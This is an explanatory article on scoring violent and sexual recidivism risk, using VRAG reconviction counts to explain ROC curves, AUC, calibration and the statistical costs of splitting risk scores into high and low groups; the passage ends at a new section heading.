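# Dichotomising recidivism risk: does ROC analysis turn a graded risk into a yes-or-no category?

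## How recidivism risk is scored and tested

Recidivism is reoffending by a person already known to the criminal justice system. Courts, parole boards, prisons and secure hospitals often have to judge how likely it is, and many use an instrument, which is a standard procedure for scoring a person's risk of reoffending. The scores are graded, so one person might get 4 and another 17. But researchers usually test the scores against whether people reoffended or not, and practitioners often use them to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to discharge a patient.

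The usual test of a recidivism risk score is receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a technique from signal detection theory that Douglas Mossman recommended for violence prediction in an influential 1994 paper. Critics in forensic psychiatry and psychology object that it discards gradations in risk and hides who chose the cutoff for "high risk". Defenders reply that it needs no cutoff. Both sides rely on the same few statistics, most of which are calculated from one small table of counts.

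### From items to a risk category

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), one of the instruments clinicians use most, has 12 items. Its developers followed 618 mentally disordered violent offenders for an average of almost seven years after discharge from a hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. They looked for characteristics that separated those with new violent charges or convictions from the rest. Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014) explain in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* that each item's weight reflects how well it separated the two groups.

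The State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a form for assessing people on admission, gives the points for each item. For example, a man who did not live with both parents continuously up to age 16 (+3), had moderate problems at elementary school (+2), never married (+1) and has a substantial record of non-violent offences (+3) has 9 points from those items. He was 30 at the time of the index offence (the offence that led to the assessment), which subtracts one point, and his victim was male, which adds one. He has schizophrenia (−3) and no personality disorder (−2), so if his other four items score 0, his total is 4. Had he been 26 at the time of the offence, it would be 7. The weights are statistical associations from the development sample and do not reflect the gravity of the offence, which is why killing the victim subtracts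 two points while causing slight injury or none adds two.

The 2013 revision, the VRAG-R, also has 12 items. It takes one to four hours to complete, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*.

A total such as 4 means little by itself, so developers and agencies group totals into risk categories. The VRAG's developers made nine, which they call bins, and published a rate of violent reoffending for each. The Tennessee form has three: Low up to −8, Medium from −7 to 13, and High from 14. The man with 4 points and a man with 13 are both Medium. The form allows some blurring near a boundary, and an assessor should report a score of −8, −9 or −10 as "Low to Medium".

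The boundaries and names of risk categories can change while the score stays the same. Static-99R is an instrument for men charged with or convicted of sexual offences. The *Revised Static-99 Coding Form* of June 2010 labelled scores from −3 to 1 "Low". The current scheme, in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), has five levels and places a score of 1 in Level III, "average risk". Helmus and colleagues encourage evaluators to write "Level III" instead of the label or beside it, because words like "average" and "low" evoke biases and emotional reactions.

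Some instruments assess risk without adding up points and looking up a band. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which the British Home Office developed for the probation service, uses a few facts about age, sex and criminal record to calculate the percentage probability of reconviction within two years. With structured professional judgement instruments such as the HCR-20, a clinician works through a fixed list of risk factors and then judges the person to be at low, moderate or high risk.

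### What counts as recidivism, and how common it is

Researchers rarely observe reoffending itself, so they count official records of it, and the count depends on which records they choose and how long they wait. *A systematic review of criminal recidivism rates worldwide* found that, within two years of release from prison, countries reported re-arrest rates of 26% to 60%, reconviction rates of 20% to 63% and reimprisonment rates of 14% to 45%. For England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Quality statement proven reoffending statistics* defines the official measure as any offence within a one-year follow-up that leads to a court conviction, caution, reprimand or warning. The Ministry reported a rate of 28.9% in *Proven reoffending statistics January to March 2024*, but cautioned that court delays may push some convictions outside the counting period.

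The base rate is the share of a population with the outcome. *Criminal recidivism rates globally* (Yukhnenko, Farouki and Fazel, 2023) reports two-year reconviction rates for released prisoners ranging from 17.6% in Norway to 54.9% in Australia. Yukhnenko and colleagues warn against using such differences to rank countries on rehabilitation, because definitions and the mix of offenders also differ. People sentenced for property offences reoffended about one and a half times as often as people sentenced for violence, and people sentenced for sexual offences about half as often. These rates cover any new offence, and base rates for violent reoffending alone are usually much lower.

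The base rate matters because the same score can correspond to quite different risks in different populations. Helmus and colleagues report that a Static-99R score of 2 corresponds to a predicted five-year sexual reoffending rate of 4.6% among men from routine correctional samples and 11.3% among men from groups selected as high in risk and need. The percentage an evaluator reports therefore depends on which population they decide the man belongs to.

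### Three places where a yes or no can enter

A graded risk can turn into two groups at three points between the assessment and its consequences.

The outcome is recorded as yes or no. A man is either reconvicted within two years or he is not, and a conviction a week after the deadline counts as none. A threatening scuffle and a near-fatal stabbing may both count as one violent reconviction. In *Actuarial prediction of violent recidivism in mentally disordered offenders*, a 2007 British test of the VRAG and the OGRS, Snowden, Gray and colleagues say the drawback of signal detection methods is that they ignore how many reconvictions there were and how serious they were.

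Dichotomising a risk score means choosing a cut-off and classing everyone at or above it as "high risk" and everyone below it as "not high risk". A scheme with three or five categories splits the scale more finely, but a user who looks only at whether someone is in the top category has still dichotomised it.

The last is the decision. A tribunal either discharges a patient or keeps him in hospital, but other decisions come in degrees, such as the intensity of supervision or the length of a treatment programme. If scores are to guide action, somebody has to decide which scores lead to which action. Helmus and colleagues favour making that link explicit. They mention a jurisdiction that wants to send the riskiest 10% of men to high-intensity treatment and could define a risk level to cover that group.

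A researcher can record the outcome as yes or no and still keep the full range of scores, and a judge can choose between two options even after hearing the risk given as a percentage. The dispute over ROC analysis is mainly about the cut-off on the score and how that cut-off relates to the decision.

### One set of counts

Snowden and colleagues studied men discharged from four medium secure hospitals in the UK between December 1992 and September 2001. Trained psychologists scored the VRAG from case files without knowing what had happened after discharge, and the researchers took convictions from a Home Office database. Violent offences included violence against the person, robbery, kidnap, rape and indecent assault. Of 421 men with a VRAG score, 364 remain in the two-year figures for violence, because the researchers removed each man from further analysis at his first reconviction for any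 offence. For example, if a man was convicted of theft in the third month, a conviction for violence in the tenth would not be counted.

Snowden and colleagues acknowledge that most violent acts never lead to a conviction, so "not violent" below means only that the database held no violent reconviction for that person.

| VRAG category | Violent reconviction | None | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
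| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 44 | 44 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 81 | 84 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 75 | 77 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 9 | 71 | 80 | 11.3% |
| 7 | 8 | 36 | 44 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 25.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 25.0% |
| All | 26 | 338 | 364 | 7.1% |

The base rate is 26 out of 364, or 7.1%. The rates generally rise with the category, although category 5 is slightly below category 4. The top two categories together contain only 16 men.

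Szmukler, Everitt and Leese (2011), in *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves*, reprinted these counts to argue that a good ROC result is of limited value to a clinician. They left out the two men in category 1, whom their total of 364 nevertheless includes. As an illustration they set the cut-off at category 7. That produces a two-by-two table:

| | Violent reconviction | None | Total |
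|---|---|---|---|
| Category 7 or above | 12 (true positives) | 48 (false positives) | 60 |
| Below category 7 | 14 (false negatives) | 290 (true negatives) | 304 |
| Total | 26 | 338 | 364 |

Four standard statistics come from this table. Two of them start from what happened and look back at the scores:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who scored at or above the cut-off: 12/26 = 0.46.
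- Specificity is the share of people without the outcome who scored below it: 290/338 = 0.86.

The other two start from the scores and look forward to what happened:

- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people at or above the cut-off who go on to have the outcome: 12/60 = 0.20.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people below the cut-off who do not: 290/304 = 0.95.

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the 12 true positives as their numerator. The cut-off identified a little under half of the men who were later reconvicted of violence (sensitivity), and one in five of the men above it were reconvicted of violence (PPV). Neither predictive value means much without the base rate. The PPV of 0.20 is nearly three times the 7.1% expected from picking patients at random, while the NPV of 0.95 is only slightly above the 93% of all patients who had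 no violent reconviction.

Predictive values also change with the base rate. Suppose an instrument kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a population of 1,000 where 200 people will have the outcome. About 92 of those 200 would score above the cut-off, along with about 114 of the other 800, so the PPV would be 0.45. This example is simplified, because neither sensitivity nor specificity is a fixed property of the instrument. Singh (2013) points out in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* that sensitivity tends to rise with the base rate and specificity tends to fall.

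### The ROC curve and the area under it

Nothing in the counts singles out category 7. The same four statistics exist for every possible cut-off:

| Cut-off | True positives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 8 or above | 4 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 7 or above | 12 | 48 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
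| 6 or above | 21 | 119 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| 5 or above | 23 | 194 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 4 or above | 26 | 275 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 3 or above | 26 | 319 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 or above | 26 | 336 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

(These figures come straight from the counts. Three of those that Szmukler and colleagues printed differ slightly: a specificity of 0.63 and a PPV of 0.14 at category 6, and a specificity of 0.97 at category 8.)

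Lowering the cut-off flags more of the men who will be violent, but also more of those who will not. Moving it from 7 to 6 adds 9 true positives and 71 false positives. Moving it from 6 to 5 adds only 2 more true positives and another 75 false positives.

An ROC curve plots this trade-off. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is one minus specificity, the share of people without the outcome who score at or above the cut-off. Each row of the table gives one point. Category 9 is near the bottom left corner at (0.01, 0.04), category 7 or above is at (0.14, 0.46), category 6 or above is at (0.35, 0.81), and category 4 or above is on the top edge at (0.81, 1.00). Joining the points with straight lines, from (0, 0), where nobody counts as high risk, to (1, 1), where everybody does, gives the curve. If an instrument ranked people no better than chance, its curve would follow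 the diagonal. Each axis is a share within one outcome group, so in principle the curve does not depend on the base rate.

The area under the curve (AUC) condenses the picture into one number. It has a second meaning that requires no geometry: it is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. The VRAG counts show this directly. Pair each of the 26 violent men with each of the 338 others, which makes 26 × 338 = 8,788 pairs. Each of the 8 violent men in category 7 outranks the 290 non-violent men in lower categories and ties with the 36 in his own, so together they contribute 8 × (290 + 18) = 2,464. Doing the same for every category gives:

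3 × 103.5 + 2 × 181.5 + 9 × 254.5 + 8 × 308 + 3 × 330.5 + 1 × 336.5 = 6,756

The violent man had the higher category in 6,081 of the 8,788 pairs, the two men tied in 1,350, and the non-violent man had the higher category in 1,357. Counting each tie as half gives a total of 6,756. Dividing this by 8,788 gives an AUC of 0.769, the same as the area under the straight-line curve.

Snowden and colleagues themselves reported an AUC of 0.776, probably because they used the full range of VRAG scores and so had fewer ties. The third decimal hardly matters with only 26 violent men in the sample. Szmukler and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.85, and an average AUC of 0.72 for the VRAG across more than 30 other studies.

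### Discrimination, calibration and the Brier score

Discrimination is how well scores rank people with the outcome above people without it. The AUC measures only discrimination, as Singh shows with a hypothetical example. A hundred men leave prison after being assessed with Static-99 (the forerunner of Static-99R), whose manual defines "high risk" as a score of 6 or above. The only man who reoffends had scored 5, and the other 99 had scored between 0 and 4. The AUC is 1.00, the maximum, because the reoffender scored higher than everyone else, even though nobody scored high enough to be classed as "high risk".

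Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match the rates later observed. The VRAG did much worse on calibration than on ranking in Snowden and colleagues' sample. Its developers had published a seven-year violent reoffending rate of 55% for category 7. At five years, the longest follow-up in the British study, 8 of the 28 men still under observation in that category (29%) had a violent reconviction. At the published rates, about 74 of all 231 men in the five-year figures would have reoffended violently, but 30 did. The shorter follow-up explains part of the gap, but Snowden and colleagues judged that adjusting for follow-up time would not narrow it much. They also note that the developers had counted charges and returns to maximum security as well as convictions. They advised trusting the VRAG's ordering of patients but not using its probabilities for individuals.

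(Singh also files PPV and NPV under calibration. That is a looser use of the word, since neither statistic involves a forecast probability.)

The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can stay the same while calibration changes. For example, halving every forecast probability leaves the ranking, and hence the AUC, unchanged, but may make calibration much worse or much better.

The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. It needs no cut-off, and a lower score is better. Suppose ten men each have a forecast of 20% and two of them reoffend. Those two contribute (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each and the other eight contribute (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 each, so the score is 0.16. With a forecast of 55% for all ten, the score would be 0.28.

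Rossegger and colleagues applied all three ideas to 206 violent offenders in the Swiss canton of Zurich, whom they followed for seven years. The VRAG's AUC was 0.72, close to its usual value, but its calibration was poor. In five of the nine categories the published rate fell outside the range consistent with the Zurich data, and the average error was about 21 percentage points per category. Rossegger and colleagues describe the Brier score of 0.18 as good overall performance. That seems generous, because ignoring the VRAG and giving every man the Zurich base rate of 18% would have scored 0.15, which is better. When the outcome is rare, even an uninformative forecast gets a low Brier score. For the 364 British patients, a forecast of 7.1% for everyone scores 0.066, and even using each category's observed two-year rate, known in hindsight, lowers the score only to 0.061.

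## What is lost when a risk score is split in two

The men whom Snowden and colleagues studied had VRAG scores from −24 to 36. The nine categories reduce that range to nine values, and a cut-off reduces it to two. Specialists in research methods have long argued that splitting a graded measure in two is nearly always a mistake. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues reviewed decades of work on the practice in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002) and knew of no study that had found a benefit. Criminologists still often split their measures, and two have published a defence of doing so.

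### Neighbours on opposite sides

MacCallum and colleagues illustrate the problem with four people, A, B, C and D, on a scale. B and C are close together near the middle, A is well below them and D is well above. Splitting the scale between B and C puts A in the same category as B, and C in the same category as D. The small difference between B and C is then treated as being as large as the difference between A and D.

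With a cut-off at category 7 of the VRAG, men in categories 6 and 7 are in the position of B and C. Their two-year rates of violent reconviction were 11.3% and 18.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, since the categories contained only 80 and 44 men. Yet the cut-off groups men in category 6 with the 17 men in category 2, none of whom had a violent reconviction, and men in category 7 with those in category 9.

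The 304 men below the cut-off had a violent reconviction rate of 4.6%, but this average describes few of them well. None of the 63 men in categories 1 to 3 had a violent reconviction, compared with 9 of the 80 in category 6. Those 9 were most of the 14 violent men whom the cut-off missed. Category 6 had a higher rate than the whole sample, so "low risk" would be a poor description of anyone in it. The zero for categories 1 to 3 is uncertain, because if the true rate were 4%, a group of 63 men would still have no violent reconvictions about one time in 13. The group above the cut-off is more uniform, with rates from 18% to 25%.

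The same thing happens with three categories. On Tennessee's form, a man with 13 points is in the same Medium band as a man who scored 20 points lower, but one more point would put the first man in the High band.

Boundaries like these are probably one reason instruments that rank people about equally well often disagree about who is high risk. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction of Recidivism among Sex Offenders* (2011) describes a study by Barbaree, Langton and Peacock of 262 sexual offenders and five instruments, one of them the VRAG. Only 20 of the men, fewer than 8%, fell in the high-risk group on all five instruments or in the low-risk group on all five. Some of that disagreement would remain without categories, because instruments differ in their items and weights. But a man close to the boundaries on several instruments can be high risk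 on one and not on another even when his scores are similar.

### How much a split costs in theory

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much splitting a score X at the median weakens its correlation, *r*, with another variable Y when both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in Y that a straight-line relationship with X accounts for.

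If X is measured in standard deviations from its mean, a person one standard deviation above average has a score of 1. The split replaces every score above the median with +1 and every score below it with −1. Because Y rises with X in a straight line, the correlation between Y and the split score is *r* multiplied by the average distance of X from its mean. For a normal distribution that distance is √(2/π), or 0.798, so a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32. Squaring 0.798 gives 2/π, or 0.637, so the split score explains about 64% of the variance in Y that the full score explained, a loss of about 36%.

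A cut-off away from the middle costs more. If *p* is the share of people above the cut-off and *h* is the height of the normal curve at that point, the multiplier is *h* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Cohen's formula gives these results:

| Position of cut-off | Share of people above it | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 0.76 | 58% |
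| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.66 | 44% |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 0.52 | 27% |

The lower rows matter most for risk assessment because "high risk" usually means a minority. For example, a cut-off at VRAG category 7 puts 16% of the British patients above it, similar to the third row.

Weaker correlations are harder to detect, so a split also wastes data. Cohen considers a study of 80 people in which the true correlation is 0.30. With the full score, the study has a 78% chance of finding a statistically significant result. A median split reduces the chance to 57%, the same as using the full score with only 50 people. A cut-off one standard deviation from the mean reduces it to 43%, the same as using the full score with 35. This loss is serious for researchers on violent reoffending, who may follow several hundred people for years and find only a few dozen violent reconvictions.

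In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues, splitting scores at the median reduced their reliability from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how the researchers defined a person's true score after the split. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not measurement error. It fell because many people are near the middle, where a small error is enough to put someone in the wrong group, and the split turns that small error into a large one. This result counts against an argument the researchers had often heard, that a score too imprecise for fine distinctions is still good enough to separate high from low.

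All these figures depend on a normal distribution and especially on a straight-line relationship. Cohen thought the multipliers might be up to 15% higher in real data, which would make the losses smaller. MacCallum and colleagues accepted that the formulas may fail with extremely skewed distributions or relationships far from straight, but expected this to be uncommon in social science. Violent reconviction is a rare yes-or-no outcome, so it is worth checking whether the theory holds there.

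### What the VRAG data lose

The AUC of a split score is easy to calculate. Pick one man with a violent reconviction and one without. The violent man ranks higher if he is above the cut-off and the other man is below it, which has a probability of sensitivity × specificity. If both are on the same side they tie, and a tie counts half. Adding the two parts and simplifying leaves:

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

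The AUC of a single cut-off is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. For the VRAG, this is (0.46 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.66 at category 7 and (0.81 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.73 at category 6. The AUC for all nine categories is 0.77. Since an AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance, the cut-off at 7 keeps about 59% of the VRAG's advantage over chance and the cut-off at 6 keeps about 85%.

With a single cut-off at 7, the violent man has the higher VRAG score in only 3,480 of the 8,788 pairs, down from 6,081 with nine categories. Ties rise from 1,350 to 4,636, which is more than half of all pairs. The split also reduces the number of pairs in which the non-violent man has the higher score, from 1,357 to 672, but it removes many more correct rankings than wrong ones.

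Correlations can be compared directly with Cohen's theory. The table below codes the VRAG category as a number from 1 to 9 and a violent reconviction as 1 or 0. The last column applies Cohen's formula to the share of men above each cut-off.

| Score used | Share of men above cut-off | AUC | Correlation with outcome | Explained variance lost | Loss predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine categories | – | 0.77 | 0.247 | – | – |
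| Cut-off at 5 | 60% | 0.66 | 0.163 | 56% | 38% |
| Cut-off at 6 | 38% | 0.73 | 0.241 | 4% | 38% |
| Cut-off at 7 | 16% | 0.66 | 0.222 | 19% | 55% |

The theory overstates the loss at two cut-offs and understates it at the other because risk does not rise in a straight line across the categories. Only 5 of the 224 men in categories 1 to 5 (2.2%) had a violent reconviction, but the rate jumps to 11.3% in category 6. A cut-off at category 6 therefore keeps nearly all of the straight-line association. Moving the cut-off one category lower loses more than half of it, because the "high" group then includes the 77 men in category 5, whose rate was 2.6%.

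The loss from splitting a recidivism score in two depends on the shape of the relationship and the position of the cut-off. In this sample it ranges from trivial to severe, so the familiar figure of 36% should not be quoted as the loss from splitting such a score.

This is less reassuring for users of cut-offs than it may seem, because category 6 is the best choice only in hindsight. The seven-year rates published by the VRAG's developers rise from 17% in category 4 to 35% in category 5 and 44% in category 6. Someone who set the cut-off where those rates first jump would have chosen 5, which turned out to be the worst of the three for the British patients. The apparent jump at 6 may also be partly due to chance, because the sample included only 26 violent men.

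A few bands do much better than one cut-off. Suppose the men form three groups: category 5 and below, category 6, and category 7 and above. Their rates are 2.2%, 11.3% and 20.0%. The 5 violent men in the lowest group tie with 219 others, the 9 in the middle group outrank 219 and tie with 71, and the 12 in the top group outrank 290 and tie with 48:

5 × 109.5 + 9 × 254.5 + 12 × 314 = 6,606

Dividing by 8,788 gives an AUC of 0.75, so three groups keep about 94% of the advantage over chance that nine categories had. These boundaries were also chosen after seeing the results, and a new sample would probably show a somewhat larger loss. Still, the argument against a single cut-off is much stronger than the argument against risk categories in general. Three or five sensibly placed bands, each reported with its observed rate, lose little of the ranking information.

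### How splitting can mislead researchers

A large enough sample can make up for the lost information, but it will not fix the next two problems, in which splitting the score leads to a wrong conclusion.

Splitting two correlated predictors can make a redundant one appear to have an effect. MacCallum and colleagues built a data set of 100 cases in which one predictor had a correlation of 0.70 with the outcome and a second had a correlation of 0.35. The predictors had a correlation of 0.50 with each other. In an ordinary regression that included both, the second predictor had an estimated effect of zero. When the researchers split both predictors at the median and repeated the analysis, the second had a statistically significant effect (p = .02). The split treated everyone "high" on the first predictor as equal, but those who were also high on the second tended to have the highest scores on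 the first, so the second predictor carried some of the information that the split had removed from the first.

Most recidivism instruments draw on the same criminal history. When researchers test whether one instrument adds anything to another and split both scores, they may conclude that a redundant instrument is useful.

The other problem concerns how researchers choose between forecasting models. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, demonstrated it in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017) by simulating 400 people whose chance of an outcome depended strongly on age and sex. About 57% of them had the outcome. He fitted four models, which used age only, sex only, both, or neither. He then turned each model's probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts, with "yes" for anything above 0.5, and calculated the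 share of correct forecasts, which is called classification accuracy.

The model that used age and ignored sex had the highest classification accuracy. By that measure, adding sex made the forecasts worse, even though Harrell had built a sex effect into the data. The AUC and a likelihood ratio statistic (which tests how much better a model fits the data with a given predictor than without it) both correctly showed that sex mattered.

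Classification accuracy was misleading because it changes only when a forecast crosses the threshold. If a better model raises someone's forecast from 0.55 to 0.90 and the person has the outcome, accuracy stays the same. If it moves another person's forecast from 0.501 to 0.499, that person's classification flips. Harrell contrasts this with "proper" scoring rules such as the Brier score, which are optimised when the forecasts equal the true probabilities. His example uses one simulated sample, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

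The problem is worse when the outcome is rare, as it is in the VRAG data. A cut-off at category 7 classifies 302 of the 364 men correctly (12 true positives and 290 true negatives), an accuracy of 83%. A cut-off at 8 raises this to 91%, and a cut-off at 9 to 92%. Predicting that nobody will be violent is 93% accurate. Judged by classification accuracy, the VRAG is therefore worse than useless, even though it ranks the violent man higher in most pairs of one violent and one non-violent man.

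Harrell extends the criticism to sensitivity and specificity, which he describes as one-sided versions of classification accuracy. Optimising them can also lead a researcher to the wrong model. The AUC is not a proper scoring rule either, because it does not measure calibration, but it did identify both predictors in his example. His demonstration is therefore an argument against choosing models by their results at one cut-off, but gives little reason to stop using the AUC to compare how well models rank people.

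### The defence from criminology

Farrington and Loeber (2000) make the main argument for dichotomising in *Some benefits of dichotomization in psychiatric and criminological research*. They analysed 506 boys aged 13 and 14 in the Pittsburgh Youth Study, a long-term study of delinquency, and compared results from dichotomous variables with those from the original variables. Splitting did not necessarily weaken the measured associations. Their conclusions about which variables best explained delinquency were also much the same with or without splitting, wherever they put the split, and with either of two kinds of regression.

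They gave several reasons for preferring two groups. Most variables in criminology and psychiatry violate the assumptions behind the ordinary correlation coefficient. Dichotomous data made it easy to study non-linear relationships, interactions between variables, and boys with several risk factors at once. A wide audience can understand the results. They also thought that measures such as the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, are often more realistic than a correlation.

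Their complaint about correlations is fair. At a VRAG cut-off of 7, 20.0% of men above the cut-off had a violent reconviction, against 4.6% of men below it, which gives an odds ratio of 5.2. The correlation is only 0.22, so it explains about 5% of the variance and makes the relationship sound negligible. It is low partly because violent reconviction was so rare. Even if all 26 violent men had been among the 60 above the cut-off, the correlation would have been only 0.62. Most readers will learn more from the two percentages than from the correlation.

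But none of this requires a split score. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives an odds ratio for each additional point on the full scale. Percentages are just as easy to read for five bands as for two. MacCallum and colleagues similarly reply that ordinary regression can test interactions without splitting anything. Contrary to Farrington and Loeber, they say that splitting completely obscures non-linear relationships. The VRAG data support this view, because a reader who saw only the rates above and below category 6 (15.0% and 2.2%) could not tell whether risk jumps at that point or rises steadily.

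The finding that associations need not weaken is correct, as the cut-off at category 6 shows. But this is weak evidence for splitting, because chance can keep an association from weakening. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 simulated samples of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.10, and a median split raised the correlation in 41% of them. With a true correlation of 0.30 and samples of 300, it did so in only 4%. A researcher who tries several splits and reports the strongest result will often be reporting a chance result.

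The Pittsburgh study also had a different purpose from a risk assessment. Farrington and Loeber wanted to know which variables matter most in explaining delinquency, and the order of importance can stay much the same even when the variables are split crudely. An assessor has to describe one person, so it doesn't help that the effects of the splits average out over 506 boys.

Many later researchers have cited the paper to justify splitting their own variables. For *Reconciling questions about dichotomizing variables in criminal justice research*, Iselin, Gallucci and DeCoster (2013) searched for every article that had cited the paper in support of the practice. They found 126 articles containing 191 reasons, very few of which were supported by either statistical theory or simulation results. Their criticism concerns how later researchers used the paper, not the Pittsburgh results themselves.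 Other researchers have often split variables without giving a reason. MacCallum and colleagues examined 958 articles published in three psychology journals between 1998 and 2000 and found 110 that contained a split variable, of which only 22 gave any justification.

The critics do not entirely agree on when dichotomising is acceptable. Streiner, in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, accepts it when a variable is highly skewed or when its relationship with another variable is non-linear. That could cover the VRAG, given the jump at category 6. Cohen would still keep the full scale and fit a curve to it. Twenty-six violent reconvictions are too few to fit an elaborate curve with much confidence, but a table of rates by category would also keep the full scale, without assuming any shape for the relationship.

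### Do people come in two kinds?

MacCallum and colleagues allow dichotomising in two rare cases. One is a count where many people score zero, such as cigarettes smoked per day, because smokers and non-smokers really are two groups. Reconvictions are a count of this type. In Snowden and colleagues' study, 32.5% of the 421 men with VRAG scores were convicted of a new offence over an average follow-up of about six years. Recording this outcome as yes or no is therefore easier to defend than splitting the risk score. It still loses a lot of information, because the number of new offences ranged up to 50 and averaged about eight among the men who had any.

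The other exception would apply to the score itself. A cut-off would mark a real division if there were two distinct kinds of people and a point on the scale that separated them. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such a natural class a *taxon* and developed methods, known as taxometrics, for detecting one. MacCallum and colleagues insist that a researcher who wants to split a scale on these grounds must first produce taxometric evidence that the types exist.

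MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut", is a common taxometric procedure. It requires at least two measures of the trait, say callousness and impulsivity. The researcher ranks people by callousness, divides the ranking at many successive points, and calculates at each point how much more impulsive, on average, the people above the cut are than the people below it. If the sample contains two kinds of people, a graph of these differences peaks where the cut best separates them. If the trait is a matter of degree, the graph has no peak and usually dips in the middle.

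Most of this research in forensic settings concerns psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include callousness, impulsivity and disregard for others' rights. The usual measure is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which has 20 items and a maximum score of 40. Researchers commonly call anyone who scores 30 or more a psychopath. The result also matters for the VRAG, because the PCL-R score is one of its 12 items.

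Three of the VRAG's developers, Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey, reported in 1994 finding a taxon among 653 mentally disordered men from a maximum-security institution. They found it in the antisocial behaviour that the PCL-R covers but not in the emotional and interpersonal traits. Quinsey and two other colleagues reported a similar result for 1,111 boys in 2001.

Guay, Ruscio and colleagues were not persuaded in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy* (2007). The 1994 researchers had scored everyone from files alone, which tend to focus on flagrant antisocial behaviour and contain less about emotional traits. They had also combined different groups of offenders, which can produce a peak even if the trait is a matter of degree. In the study of boys, the researchers had weakened the test by splitting their items before running it. Guay and colleagues raised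 a similar objection to a 2005 study by Vasey and colleagues, who reported a taxon among 386 children and adolescents after adding 60 juvenile offenders to improve their chances of finding one.

Guay and colleagues' own study was much larger. They used PCL-R ratings of 4,865 male prisoners from 15 samples in Canada and the United States. All the ratings were based on interviews as well as files, and 927 of the men scored 30 or more. They also simulated data with and without a taxon that otherwise matched the real data. They then measured which simulation the real graphs resembled more, on an index from 0 (a matter of degree) to 1 (two kinds), with 0.5 favouring neither.

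The two main analyses gave values of 0.272 and 0.265, which clearly supported a difference of degree. Separate analyses of the components of psychopathy were less consistent. Ten of the twelve supported a difference of degree, but one gave exactly 0.500 and another 0.537. None of the graphs had the peak that a taxon should produce. The results were broadly the same at each prison security level and for Black and white prisoners separately, though some subgroup values for individual components were close to or above 0.5. One of the four researchers was Robert Hare, who created the checklist and had proposed the cut-off of 30.

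In 2006, Edens and colleagues studied a smaller sample of 876 men in prisons and court-ordered drug treatment. They analysed the same combination of PCL-R items that had produced the apparent taxon in 1994 and found no sign of one.

Walters, Knight and Thornton (2009), in *Latent Structure of Sexual Violence Risk*, later applied MAMBAC and two other taxometric procedures to the scores of 503 male sexual offenders on six risk instruments and the PCL-R. The instruments included Static-99 and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, a close relative of the VRAG. The results consistently indicated that risk of sexual violence is a matter of degree. Walters, Knight and colleagues (2016), in *Child molestation and psychopathy*, reached the same conclusion about psychopathy in three samples of 188, 555 and 1,404 sexual offenders. The samples overlapped, so they are not three independent confirmations.

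These results fit a wider pattern in psychology. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) collected 311 taxometric findings on a wide range of traits and disorders. Of these, 38.9% favoured a taxon, but far fewer did so in more recent studies. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) included only studies that had compared real data with both types of simulation, as Guay and colleagues did. Among those 317 findings, the ones that favoured differences of degree outnumbered the ones that favoured distinct kinds by five to one.

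The exception that would justify splitting a risk score therefore looks unlikely to apply. The evidence is indirect for the VRAG, since none of these studies tested its total score, and a sample of 503 could miss a rare type of offender. But the larger and better studies provide evidence against treating 30 on the PCL-R, or category 7 on the VRAG, as the boundary of a natural class. MacCallum and colleagues point out that even if such a class existed, a cut-off would still put some people on the wrong side and hide the differences within each group.

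## The defence that ROC analysis was adopted to avoid a single cut-off

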